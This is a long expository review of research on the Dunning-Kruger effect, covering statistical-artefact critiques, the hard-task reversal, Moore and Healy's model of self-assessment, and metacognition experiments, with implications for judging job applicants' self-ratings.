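Krueger and Mueller used one test to measure skill and another to calculate overestimation, so that the same luck would not affect both. In their data, the link between low skill and overrating then disappeared. But Feld and colleagues point out that an unreliable measure of skill pushes the result towards zero. If a test is mostly luck, the people it classes as weak are hardly weaker than the rest, and a real difference between weak and strong people will not show up. So the failure to find an effect after this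 correction is weak evidence that there is none.

Feld and colleagues used a better measure, students' average first-year grade. Four weeks before the exam in a second-year economics course at Maastricht University, students predicted their exam grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Students whose predictions came within a quarter of a point entered a lottery for €20 vouchers. The 67 students with complete records predicted 7.07 on average and received 6.45.

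In the ordinary analysis, overestimation fell by 0.77 grade points for each extra point on the exam. Feld and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of the exam grade that first-year grades could predict. This part should contain no exam-day luck, since students had received the last of their first-year grades at least eight months earlier. Overestimation then fell by 0.60 points for each point of skill, so b, the slope of the line, rose from 0.23 to 0.40. The correction removed about a fifth of the apparent effect, and a large effect remained. The ends of the scale could not have caused the remaining effect, since only one student had the lowest possible grade and none had the highest.

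The remaining 0.60 may be slightly too small, because students who were lucky in their first year might have become more confident, which would hide some of the effect. Still, 67 students on one course are a small sample, and the corrected slope does not show why the predictions were so flat. Students who knew little about their chances and sensibly guessed near the average would produce the same result as students who lacked the skill to judge themselves.

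Feld and colleagues also say that the correction in the 2008 paper by Ehrlinger and colleagues divided the slope of the errors by the test's reliability, which would make the bias worse. That would be a mistake, but it would have increased the overrating among the lowest scorers. The correction instead reduced it slightly, as dividing the slope of the self-ratings should.

The two studies also asked people to estimate their scores at different times. People who guess their score after a test already know something about their luck, such as whether the questions suited what they had revised. If they take this into account, luck distorts the pattern less than when people predict their score beforehand. Feld and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be smaller, but still present, in studies like those of 1999.

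### Real people beside the simulated ones

Gaze's simulation grew out of a larger project led by the geologist Edward Nuhfer. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) compared random numbers with answers from 1,154 real people in several kinds of graph. They found that averaging self-ratings within quarters creates misleading patterns, as does plotting each person's error against their score. A scatterplot of self-ratings against scores, with one dot per person and a fitted line, distorts the data least.

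The real participants, who ranged from first-year undergraduates to professors, rated their ability to answer each of 25 questions about how science works and then took the test. Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, report that the average self-rating was 74.8 per cent and the average score 73.6 per cent, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two. Sorting the participants into quarters produced the familiar crossing lines. But about half of them rated themselves within 10 percentage points of their true score, and only 5.3 per cent overrated themselves by more than 30 points. Nuhfer and colleagues would reserve the phrase "unskilled and unaware of it" for this 5.3 per cent.

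They also compared people by academic status instead of by score. This avoids the double dipping because luck on the test doesn't affect academic status. The 448 first- and second-year students overestimated their scores by 2.1 points on average, and the 69 professors underestimated theirs by 2.4. The students' errors were more widely spread, so the professors judged themselves more accurately, but the students as a group were barely overconfident.

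This comparison is weaker evidence against Kruger and Dunning than it appears. Eleven per cent of the new students scored in the top quarter, and averaging their results with those of weaker students will hide some of the overrating that a comparison of low and high skill would reveal. The high correlation also depends on people rating themselves question by question, with the questions in front of them, which job applicants can rarely do.

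A newer study by two of the same researchers suggests that some low scorers were not trying. *Unskilled but Aware of It* (Nuhfer and Fleisher, 2026) compared 11,229 people who took the science test with 11,229 simulated people who answered at random. At least 90 per cent of the real participants appeared to answer seriously, and they underestimated their scores as often as they overestimated them. Random guessers could account for nearly all the people who grossly overrated themselves. Nuhfer and Fleisher add that many low scorers knew they had done badly, and the researchers take this as evidence against the dual-burden account.

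Guessing is a plausible explanation for a test with nothing at stake, but much less plausible for the Maastricht exam or for the Cornell psychology exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied, where students' grades depended on the answers and the weakest still overrated themselves. Random guessers "could" account for the gross overrating, but a person who knows nothing and tries hard may give answers that look the same as random ones.

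### Testing for something beyond the straight line

If a single line with b below 1 can produce the pattern, evidence for a special defect must come from a departure from that line. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed looking for two such departures.

The first departure is unequal scatter around a straight line that predicts self-ratings from measured skill. If unskilled people are worse judges of themselves, their self-ratings should lie further from the line, so absolute distance from the line should be negatively correlated with skill. Statisticians check for this correlation with the Glejser test. The second departure is curvature. If self-knowledge improves with skill, self-ratings should hardly rise with skill among weak people and rise more steeply among strong ones, so a curve should fit better than a line.

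Gignac and Zajenkowski measured the intelligence of 929 people and asked them to rate their own. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) recount in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* that the data showed a Dunning-Kruger effect when people were grouped into quarters by measured intelligence, as is usual, but not in either of the new tests. The relation between measured and self-rated intelligence was essentially a straight line, and the correlation between measured intelligence and distance from that line was −0.05.

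Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski had scored the self-ratings. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in steps of 5. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only 1 per cent of people exceed. Hiller thought that someone marking box 20 more likely meant to be ahead of about 80 per cent of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. Similarly, box 10 became an IQ of 85, when the person probably meant about 96. Hiller argued that the conversion understates how much low scorers overrate themselves and overstates how much high scorers do, which hides the effect.

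*The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the same procedure. It quotes the detail that the boxes came in five groups labelled from "very low" to "very high", which makes them harder to interpret. Someone who marks box 20 has chosen the top of the "high" group and may not have been thinking of a percentage.

Hiller's examples concern the gap between a person's stated and actual IQ. The Glejser test instead uses the distance from a fitted line. Multiplying every self-rating by 5 and adding a constant cannot change the test's result or make a curved relation straight. The remaining question is whether the boxes represent equal steps in people's minds. Gignac and Zajenkowski settled this for their own data in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023). They converted the boxes as Hiller had suggested, reran the analysis and still found no evidence of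 the effect.

Hofer and colleagues avoided the problem by showing 281 people a graph of how IQ scores are distributed and asking them to place themselves on a scale from 55 to 145. Comparing quarters suggested a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. The newer tests gave some support for the effect, but only in verbal intelligence, where people were also worst at judging themselves. Lebuda and colleagues ran two studies of creativity, the second with 317 people, and found the effect every time they compared quarters but not consistently with the newer tests.

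But *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) found the effect when it applied the earlier models to a nationally representative group of British people followed from birth. It combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 and compared them with what the children said at 10 and 16 about being clever and doing well at school. Boys rated themselves higher relative to their ability than girls did, but the effect did not depend on gender. Clearer Thinking also confirmed an effect with both tests in its own IQ data, though it doubts whether this is a "real" Dunning-Kruger effect.

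Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Hofer and colleagues' participants were university students, so few can have had very low ability. A birth cohort includes many more such people, and combining 18 tests reduces the role of luck. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, used more flexible curves and described the effect in the subtitle as a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". Clearer Thinking summarises the finding as an effect confined to a small share of people with very low IQ scores. If that is right, studies of students would usually miss it, and so would most employers, since few people with very low scores apply for skilled work.

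The tests also have a weakness. If everyone in the bottom half rated themselves at exactly 60, whatever their skill, their self-ratings would show no self-knowledge but would have very little scatter. The Glejser test could make these weak people look like the better judges of themselves. Lebuda and colleagues also note that the test does not distinguish overrating from underrating. Gignac now prefers the test for curvature. Even a perfectly straight line with equal scatter would not show that people judge themselves well, only that the weak and the strong are equally poor at it.

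### What "artefact" means here

A much stronger form of the statistical objection has also become popular. An online essay, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, states that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology". It argues that because researchers calculate the error by subtracting the test score from the self-rating, plotting the error against the score partly compares the score with itself, which produces a pattern even in random data.

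The calculation is correct, but it does not show that the overrating is unreal. Random self-ratings represent people who have no idea how skilled they are, so finding the pattern in them shows that a total lack of self-knowledge produces it. Gaze's fictional bottom quarter really do overrate themselves by 37.5 points, and if real people behaved like them, this would be a striking fact about human psychology.

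Strictly, an artefact is a result that comes from the method of measurement rather than from the people measured. Luck on the test produces an artefact because it makes people appear to have misjudged their skill when they have not. In the Maastricht study, luck accounted for about a fifth of the effect. A shallow line that remains after correcting for luck is a fact about the participants, as is a general tendency to overrate oneself. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raises the question of why the objection has not got through to people after nearly twenty years of papers in leading journals. One reason may be that the word "artefact" suggests the overrating is an illusion, when anyone who has marked exams knows it is real.

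The critique means that the graph alone cannot show that weak performers have a special defect in self-knowledge. They do overrate themselves more than others do, so claim A survives, but the graph would look much the same if skilled people had equally little insight and simply had less room to overrate themselves. Showing that low skill damages self-knowledge takes other evidence, such as the 1999 training experiment or direct measures of how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

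Claim C is true only if b is below zero. Feld and colleagues call it unrealistic that self-assessed skill would stay constant or decline as actual skill rises, and their corrected estimate of 0.40 is well above zero. If b is 0.2, two groups 75 percentile points apart in skill differ by only 15 points in average self-rating, which is too little to be much use to an employer.

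## Hard tasks, where the best performers misjudge their rank most

The students in the 1999 studies, as a group, placed themselves well above the 50th percentile. But when a task feels hard enough, most people think they are worse than average, and the best performers misjudge their rank most.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) demonstrated this in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it*. In three studies, students estimated their percentile rank on trivia quizzes or a word game, each of which had an easier and a harder version. For some quizzes, the versions differed only in how close a guess had to be to count as correct. For example, when students guessed the year a writer won the Nobel Prize, the easier version accepted any answer within 30 years of the right one, and the harder version only answers within 5.

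After the easier tasks, people at every skill level thought they had done well compared with others, so the top performers were nearly right about their rank and the bottom performers placed themselves far too high, as in the 1999 studies. After the harder tasks, people at every level thought they had done badly, so the bottom performers were nearly right and the top performers placed themselves far too low. On moderately difficult tasks, the two groups were about equally wrong. Ehrlinger and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people's self-ratings were strongly related to which version of the task they had taken and only weakly to how well they had done.

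The straight line from the preceding section shows why this happens. With an average self-rating of 65 and a slope of 0.2, the bottom quarter rated themselves 45 points too high and the top quarter 15 points too low. Suppose a harder task lowers the average self-rating to 35 and leaves the slope at 0.2. The bottom quarter now rate themselves at 27.5, which is 15 points too high. The top quarter rate themselves at 42.5, which is 45 points too low, so they now make the larger error, the reverse of the pattern in the 1999 graph.

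With any slope between 0 and 1, the bottom quarter are further off when the average self-rating is above 50, and the top quarter are further off when it is below 50. Low performers seem to judge their rank well after a hard task only because everyone rates themselves low and low performers do rank low. Burson and her colleagues concluded that people at all levels of skill have similar trouble judging their rank. Even in the hard-task example, the top quarter rate themselves 15 points higher than the bottom quarter do, so claim C, that people with higher self-ratings are less skilled, is false there too.

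### The worse-than-average effect

The reversal happens only when people as a group rate themselves below average. Psychologists call this the worse-than-average effect, and Kruger described it in a 1999 paper separate from his work with Dunning. He asked students to compare themselves with their peers on four easy abilities, such as using a computer mouse, and four hard ones, such as programming a computer. They tended to rate themselves above average on the easy abilities and below average on the hard ones. Kruger proposed that people start from their own skill and don't allow enough for others finding the same things easy or hard.

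People can greatly underestimate how they compare with others on hard tasks. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students estimated, on average, that they had a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. The true average must be about 50 per cent, since one student in each pair has to win.

Kruger's finding has also held up well. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) repeated his study with a preregistered plan and added easier and harder versions of the same abilities. For driving, the easier version was driving an automatic car at home, and the harder one was driving a manual car in a foreign country. People placed themselves above average on the easier versions and below average on the harder ones, although the effects were smaller than Kruger's.

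Part of the effect may come from vague questions. Moore (2007), in *When good = better than average*, gave 139 students a simple or a difficult trivia quiz. Those who took the simple quiz got an average of 8.9 of the 10 questions right, and those who took the difficult one got 2.0. He asked them to rate themselves against other test-takers in several ways. On a verbal scale from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"), the simple-quiz group averaged 4.96 and the difficult-quiz group 3.30. When asked what percentage of the group had scored below them, they gave average answers of 58.8 and 39.7 per cent. The difficulty of the quiz accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in answers on the verbal scale and 14 per cent of the variation in percentile ranks.

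Moore thinks that people who have done well at something easy tend to tick "above average" partly because they are reporting how well they did, not how they compare with others. In later experiments in the same paper, people made the same mistake when comparing strangers whose scores they could see, but only on vague scales. In the first experiment, however, the effect persisted when students gave precise percentile ranks, even though Moore had told about a third of them their actual rank. The effect also appeared when students could bet up to $3 on beating a random opponent. The simple group bet $1.64 on average, while the difficult group bet $1.01.

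### How sensible people can place themselves too low

Moore and Healy's theory explains why people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but rank themselves too low relative to others. It assumes people know their own results imperfectly and other people's results even less well. When they lack information, they fall back on what they expected before they started.

Suppose someone expects the average score on a ten-question quiz to be 5. The quiz turns out to be hard, the average is 3, and this person also scores 3. Afterwards they have an impression of their own score, which is right on average but not exact. A careful reasoner will therefore settle on a figure between the impression and the earlier expectation. How far to lean each way depends on three variances, which measure uncertainty:

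- the variance in how hard quizzes are, here 4
- the variance in how people differ from one another on the same quiz, here 4
- the variance of the error in a person's impression of their own score, here 2

For one's own score, the weight on the earlier expectation is the third variance divided by the sum of all three, or 2/10 = 0.2. (The paper prints a different formula for this weight, apparently by mistake.) The person's best guess is

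own score = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4

To guess how others did, they use their own result as a clue to how hard the quiz was. It is an imperfect clue, because a low score could also mean that they personally did badly. The weight on the earlier expectation is now the second variance divided by the sum of the first two, or 4/8 = 0.5. So

others' score = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 4.2

This person overestimates their score by 0.4 and believes they did 0.8 worse than other people, when they did exactly as well. The table applies the same two steps to three people on this quiz and three on an easy quiz with an average score of 7.

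| Quiz | Actual score | Guess for self | Guess for others | Believed lead | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, average 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | −1.6 | −2 |
| | 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | +2 |
| Easy, average 7 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | −2 |
| | 7 | 6.6 | 5.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| | 9 | 8.2 | 6.6 | +1.6 | +2 |

In both halves of the table, the person who scores 5 expected a 5 and concludes that they are average. On the hard quiz, this person is a strong performer who ranks themselves too low, while on the easy quiz they are a weak performer who ranks themselves too high, as in the 1999 study. Both reason the same way from the same information, so neither is worse at judging themselves. Dunning argues that experts underrate themselves because they overestimate what their peers know, which is similar to the second step.

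Moore and Healy do not think people actually do these sums. Their theory requires only that people end up with beliefs somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced, and that they learn more about themselves than about others.

### Eighteen quizzes

To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard, on subjects such as science, sport and films. Before and after each quiz, students predicted their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for doing well and for predicting accurately. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start out thinking they were better than average.

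The table shows what students believed after taking each quiz but before learning their score. Overplacement here is the lead a student thought they had over the other person, minus their actual lead.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average guess for self | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

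Across the 18 quizzes, average overestimation and average overplacement moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of −0.64. The students' earlier expectations also influenced their guesses about the other person more than their guesses about themselves, which is the most important step in the reasoning. They did not get better with practice, although they saw the true scores after every round.

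The average score on the hard quizzes was only 0.71 out of 10, so guesses could hardly be too low, which must account for some of the overestimation. The same limit may also contribute to the underplacement, because guesses about other people's scores are less precise and so can be too high by more.

A much less artificial setting gives similar results for scores. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) compared the tasks that students reported they could do with those they could demonstrate in an oral examination. The tasks ran from easy to hard, and none of the students' 208 overestimates were on the first 51. On the last nine, an average of 17.6 per cent of claims were overestimates, though most students who reported a task could still do it. The study did not examine how students ranked, so it supports only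 the half of Moore and Healy's theory that concerns scores.

The guessed scores in the 1999 studies may also reflect how hard the tests were for each person. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) points out that a task that is hard for a weak performer may be easy for a strong one. If people generally overestimate themselves on tasks they find hard, the weak will overestimate themselves most on any given test. The paper reports that overconfidence fell as ability rose, and attributes this to difficulty.

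### The reply from Dunning's side

Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included Kruger and Dunning, objected that Burson and her colleagues had picked unfamiliar tasks and made them unusually easy or hard. Such tasks show what can happen at the extremes, but people mostly judge themselves on things they have done before. Partly for that reason, Ehrlinger and colleagues studied a real exam and a debating tournament. In the four of their studies that asked for percentile ranks, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 48 points on average, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 20. The top quarter did not misjudge their rank more than the bottom quarter in any of the four.

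They also argued that the 1999 tests were not easy. Students answered 49 to 66 per cent of the logic and grammar questions correctly, and the weakest solved almost none of the card puzzles. If hard tasks lead weak performers to rate themselves modestly, these students should have done so.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the argument is about how hard a task feels. The weakest students thought they had solved more than half of the card puzzles, so the puzzles cannot have felt very hard to them. The students in the exam study thought they had scored 80 per cent on average, but they had scored 71. A test that is harder than it feels should produce overplacement on Burson's account too. Kruger and Dunning's idea that unskilled people miss their own mistakes is a plausible explanation for why people do not notice the difficulty, so the two accounts are less opposed than the exchange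 suggests.

Dunning added in his 2011 review that trivia questions often leave people aware that they do not know the answer, and that his account was never meant to cover such cases. This is a fair limit on what the trivia studies can show. He supported it by saying that Burson's participants rated themselves below average on all the tasks. However, those who took the easier quiz in the first study put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average.

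He also argued that if people's only problem were translating a score into a rank, weak performers would guess their scores correctly, and they do not. This is evidence against an explanation based on ranks alone, but not against Moore and Healy's theory, which predicts that people will overestimate low scores.

The disagreement doesn't undermine either result. The worst performers have mostly misjudged their rank more than the best performers on familiar tests that feel manageable, as in the 1999 study, while the reverse happens on tasks that feel very hard.

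### Applicants for work that seems hard

A competitive job can resemble either kind of task. If applicants think most people would struggle with the work, and know little about how other candidates perform, even very capable ones may decide that they are average or worse. They need not be timid or lack insight to do so, because, like the person who scored 5 on the hard quiz, they know how much they struggle but cannot see others struggling. The same reasoning may affect whether people enter a contest.

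Whether applicants overrate or underrate themselves can depend on how a question is worded. The same applicant may slightly overstate how many of a list of difficult tasks they can do, but place themselves too low when asked whether they are among the best candidates. An employer could therefore be wrong to read the first answer as arrogance or the second as weakness.

Self-ratings are also hard to compare if applicants have different work in mind. Korbmacher and colleagues changed people's self-placement by describing a harder version of the same ability. A programmer who takes "experienced with databases" to mean designing one for millions of users may therefore rate themselves lower than an equally skilled programmer who takes it to mean writing simple queries. If better programmers tend to imagine the harder version, this could weaken the relation between self-rating and skill, or reverse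 it. None of the experiments on difficulty tested this among job applicants.

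## Two direct tests of whether low skill causes poor self-knowledge

Weak performers may overrate themselves because they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account holds, or because everyone's self-ratings are imprecise and usually too optimistic. The familiar graph looks much the same in both cases, so two groups of researchers looked for other signs that weak performers are worse at judging their own answers. Both found them but drew opposite conclusions.

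### A model of people judging their own answers

In 2021, Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's 1999 logic and grammar studies, using as many of the original questions as Kruger and Dunning could supply. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded anyone who twice failed a check on the instructions. This left 3,515 people for the grammar test and 3,543 for the logic test, compared with 84 and 45 in 1999. They needed so many because the two explanations differ mainly in their predictions for people with very low or very high scores, who are rare.

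On average, participants answered 10.2 of the 20 grammar questions correctly but thought they had answered 12.5 correctly. On the logic test, they scored 9.5 on average and estimated 10.9. As in 1999, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores considerably.

Jansen and colleagues then built a mathematical model of someone estimating their own score. The person begins with an expectation about their ability, forms an impression of whether each answer was right, and combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The impressions can be mistaken. If p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, and e is the chance that they misjudge an answer, then

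chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers right answers that the person recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers that they mistake for right ones. (The full model also allows for lucky guesses.)

Suppose a strong student gets 80 per cent of the questions right and a weak student gets 30 per cent. If neither ever misjudges an answer, they will think they got 80 and 30 per cent right. If both misjudge 40 per cent of their answers, they will think they got 56 and 46 per cent right. If both misjudge half, each will think they got 50 per cent right, whatever their actual score. A sensible person with such poor evidence will rely mostly on what they expected before the test.

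The model can therefore produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern even if weak students judge their answers as well as strong students do. Optimistic expectations raise everyone's self-ratings, and a high error rate in judging answers makes those ratings vary less with actual scores. Jansen and colleagues compared this version, in which everyone has the same error rate, with a version representing the dual-burden account, in which the error rate falls as the score rises.

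The table shows the error rates that best matched people's guesses. The last column shows how much the second version reduced the model's total squared error, a measure of how far its predictions were from the guesses.

| Test | Same error rate for everyone | Error rate with 6 of 20 right | Error rate with 15 of 20 right | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 40% | 42% | 37.5% | 1.0% |
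| Logic | 45% | 45.5% | 38.75% | 1.6% |

The second version fitted better on both tests, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right. Dunning cited the result as support for the 1999 account.

But the improvement was small. A sample of more than 3,000 people can reveal a difference that hardly matters in practice, and here a person with 6 right answers misjudged only a few more answers in every hundred than a person with 15. McIntosh and Della Sala objected that the difference in error rates explained only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had done, the two versions gave indistinguishable predictions.

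Jansen and colleagues also did not ask people about individual answers. They inferred the error rates from guesses about the total score, and they acknowledge that a change in how firmly people hold their expectations would produce similar curves. A weak student might notice plenty of mistakes and still believe they are good at grammar. People do seem to revise their self-ratings too little in some tasks. In the first creativity study by Lebuda and colleagues, the correlation between self-rated and actual rank was 0.20 before the task and only 0.28 afterwards.

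### Ninety puzzles and a confidence rating for each

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers did ask participants about individual answers. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose their main analyses to suit the results.

The participants were 151 students and graduates, most from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two shapes completed it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds. Participants first attempted 48 puzzles, which the researchers used to measure skill. They then attempted another 90 and rated their confidence after each answer, from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on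 the 90 puzzles.

Because skill was measured on separate puzzles, luck on the second set could not affect who counted as weak. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Less skilled people overrated their rank more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and the error in self-rated rank. The correlation between skill and the error in estimated scores was −0.43.

The researchers used the confidence ratings to calculate three measures of metacognition.

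**Metacognitive sensitivity** is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is usually sure when right and doubtful when wrong has high sensitivity. It has the same units as performance on the puzzles, where a performance of 1 means about 69 per cent correct and 2 means about 84 per cent, if the person does not favour either answer position.

**Metacognitive efficiency** is sensitivity divided by performance. It measures how fully people use the information they have when they judge their answers. Suppose a strong solver has a performance of 2 and a sensitivity of 1.6, while a weak solver has 1 and 0.8. The weak solver's confidence is a much poorer guide to which answers are right, but both have an efficiency of 0.8.

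**Metacognitive bias** is a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. The researchers measured it by averaging each person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then taking the midpoint of the two averages. Someone who averages 3.4 when right and 2.2 when wrong has a bias of 2.8, however many puzzles they solve. This keeps strong solvers from seeming more confident just because they have more right answers to be confident about.

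The table shows how each measure correlated with performance on the same 90 puzzles and with skill on the earlier 48.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | Correlation with earlier skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Efficiency | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Bias | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Weak solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning had predicted. But the correlations between skill and efficiency, meaning how well solvers used the information they had, were too weak to distinguish from zero. Weak solvers were also less confident than strong solvers, even after adjustment for how many puzzles they got right.

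The efficiency result could hide a modest advantage for strong solvers. Dividing by performance gives anyone whose performance score is too high by luck an efficiency score that is too low, which tends to create a negative correlation between the two. Using earlier skill instead largely avoids this problem, because luck on those puzzles was separate, and the correlation was almost the same.

### Were the weak solvers overconfident?

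The weakest solvers did little better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3, just below the middle of the scale. They were overconfident if people who are guessing should choose the lowest rating. The researchers rejected this reading because the best solvers also rated their confidence at about 2.3 on the puzzles they got wrong. They concluded that the weakest solvers were as doubtful as strong solvers are when a puzzle is too hard for them.

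This argument is reasonable, but the scale can't show whether it is correct, because "very uncertain" does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, and people may avoid the bottom of a scale for reasons unrelated to confidence. If participants had given percentages, the researchers could have compared them with the true success rate. The results do show that confidence rose with skill, which is the opposite of what claim C says about job applicants. Overall self-ratings also rose with performance (correlations of 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score).

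### What the path analysis adds

The researchers next asked whether poor metacognition caused the overrating. They used path analysis to split the relation between skill and self-rating error into the part explained by performance on the 90 puzzles and the parts explained by metacognitive sensitivity, efficiency and bias. If the dual-burden account is right, the metacognitive measures should help explain why less skilled people overrate themselves.

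Differences in metacognition did not explain the pattern in self-rated rank. The total relation was −0.54, made up of −0.69 through performance and +0.15 through the three metacognitive measures together, so these differences slightly weakened the pattern. The researchers concluded that their data "refute the dual-burden account" and fit the noise-plus-bias model instead. McIntosh, Della Sala and others had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about much simpler tasks, pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been.

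The evidence on estimated scores is less clear. In the full model, the part through performance was −0.17 and the part through metacognition was −0.12, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The result resembled the one for ranks only after the researchers dropped efficiency and bias from the model. The part through performance was then −0.45, and the part through sensitivity was +0.15.

They also compared these models with one that contained only performance. AIC, a standard index of fit, favoured this simplest model by a very large margin, but the comparison carries little weight because AIC can compare only models of the same data, and the simplest model left out the metacognitive measures. It therefore had fewer variables to account for, which lowers AIC whether or not metacognition matters.

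A more basic limitation is that the error in a self-rating is calculated as the self-rating minus performance. As the researchers point out, performance must therefore explain much of the error whenever self-ratings change little with performance. The path analysis confirms that self-ratings did not follow performance closely, but it cannot fully explain why.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies conclude that weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues inferred this from participants' guesses about their total scores, while *Skill and self-knowledge* measured it puzzle by puzzle. The studies differ on what this weakness means and how much of the overrating it explains.

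Weak performers can know less about their mistakes because they have less information. Someone with poor eyesight who reads an eye chart has to guess at the blurred letters, and can't say which guesses were right because all the letters look equally blurred. This person has low sensitivity but may judge what they see well, and may also know that their eyesight is bad. The same can be true of someone who can't solve a puzzle.

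This link between performance and sensitivity is common. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that measures not adjusted for performance depend strongly on it, and that no alternative clearly outperformed the efficiency ratio. But it also found that people's general level of confidence affects the ratio, which complicates the comparison in the puzzle experiment, where the weak solvers were less confident.

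The error rate in Jansen and colleagues' model is closer to sensitivity than to efficiency, because it does not separate having little information from using information badly. Low scorers could therefore have a higher error rate even if they monitor themselves normally. The better fit of the second model supports the idea that weak performers lack insight, but it does not show that their metacognition is defective.

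### What a defender of the dual-burden account can still maintain

The dual-burden account can hold even if weak performers have no separate defect in self-monitoring. If they do not know the right answers, they also lack the information they need to spot their mistakes, so teaching them should improve both their skill and their self-knowledge. The 1999 training experiment supports this version, because weak students lowered their self-ratings sharply after they learned how to solve the card puzzles.

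A defender can also object that the path analysis could have missed the effect of poor insight, because it tested for an effect in the same direction for everyone. Poor insight should make people fall back on a middling self-rating, which is too high for a weak performer and too low for a strong one.

The task matters too. People who cannot find the pattern in a grid puzzle may realise that they are guessing, but someone who applies a wrong rule gets no such warning. *Skill and self-knowledge* accepts this exception and says that such people may give wrong answers with high confidence. This may be the more important case for many jobs, because a bookkeeper or programmer who has learned a bad method can use it for years without feeling unsure.

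Dunning gives an example from medical training, in which 36 of 95 students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation failed the test. Only three of the 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of their performance. After watching it, 17 realised it. The other 19 still did not recognise their failure, which suggests they did not know what good resuscitation looks like. The example would be stronger with figures for the students who passed, because if every student had simply assumed they had passed, the result before the video would have been much the same.

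The popular version of the account is much harder to defend. It says that low-skilled people are more confident than highly skilled people because they cannot see their own mistakes, and neither study supports it. There is also no good evidence that a lack of insight explains most of the overrating in the familiar Dunning-Kruger graph.

### Tests since 2024

Some of the most favourable recent evidence for Kruger and Dunning comes from Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*. They asked 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their score on a quiz that counted towards their grade, then to rate their confidence in that estimate on a five-point scale. If weak students have some idea that their estimates are wrong, they should be less confident when their estimates are further off.

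Students in the bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average and estimated 71, while those in the top quarter scored 89 and estimated 86. In the top quarter, students whose estimates were further off were less confident in them, but in the bottom quarter such students were more confident. Coutinho and colleagues took this as support for the view that people need knowledge to recognise what they do not know.

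A simpler explanation also fits their data. In every quarter, students who guessed a higher score were more confident in their guess. Nearly all the errors in the bottom quarter were overestimates, so the students with the highest guesses were usually the furthest from the truth. The top quarter had little room to overestimate, so their large errors must mostly have been guesses that were too low, and students with high guesses tended to be closer. A general link between optimism and confidence could therefore produce both results even if weak and strong students had equal insight. The link between error and confidence in the bottom quarter was also weak, as the size of the error accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in confidence. On average, the bottom quarter were less confident in their estimates than the top quarter (3.2 against 3.9).

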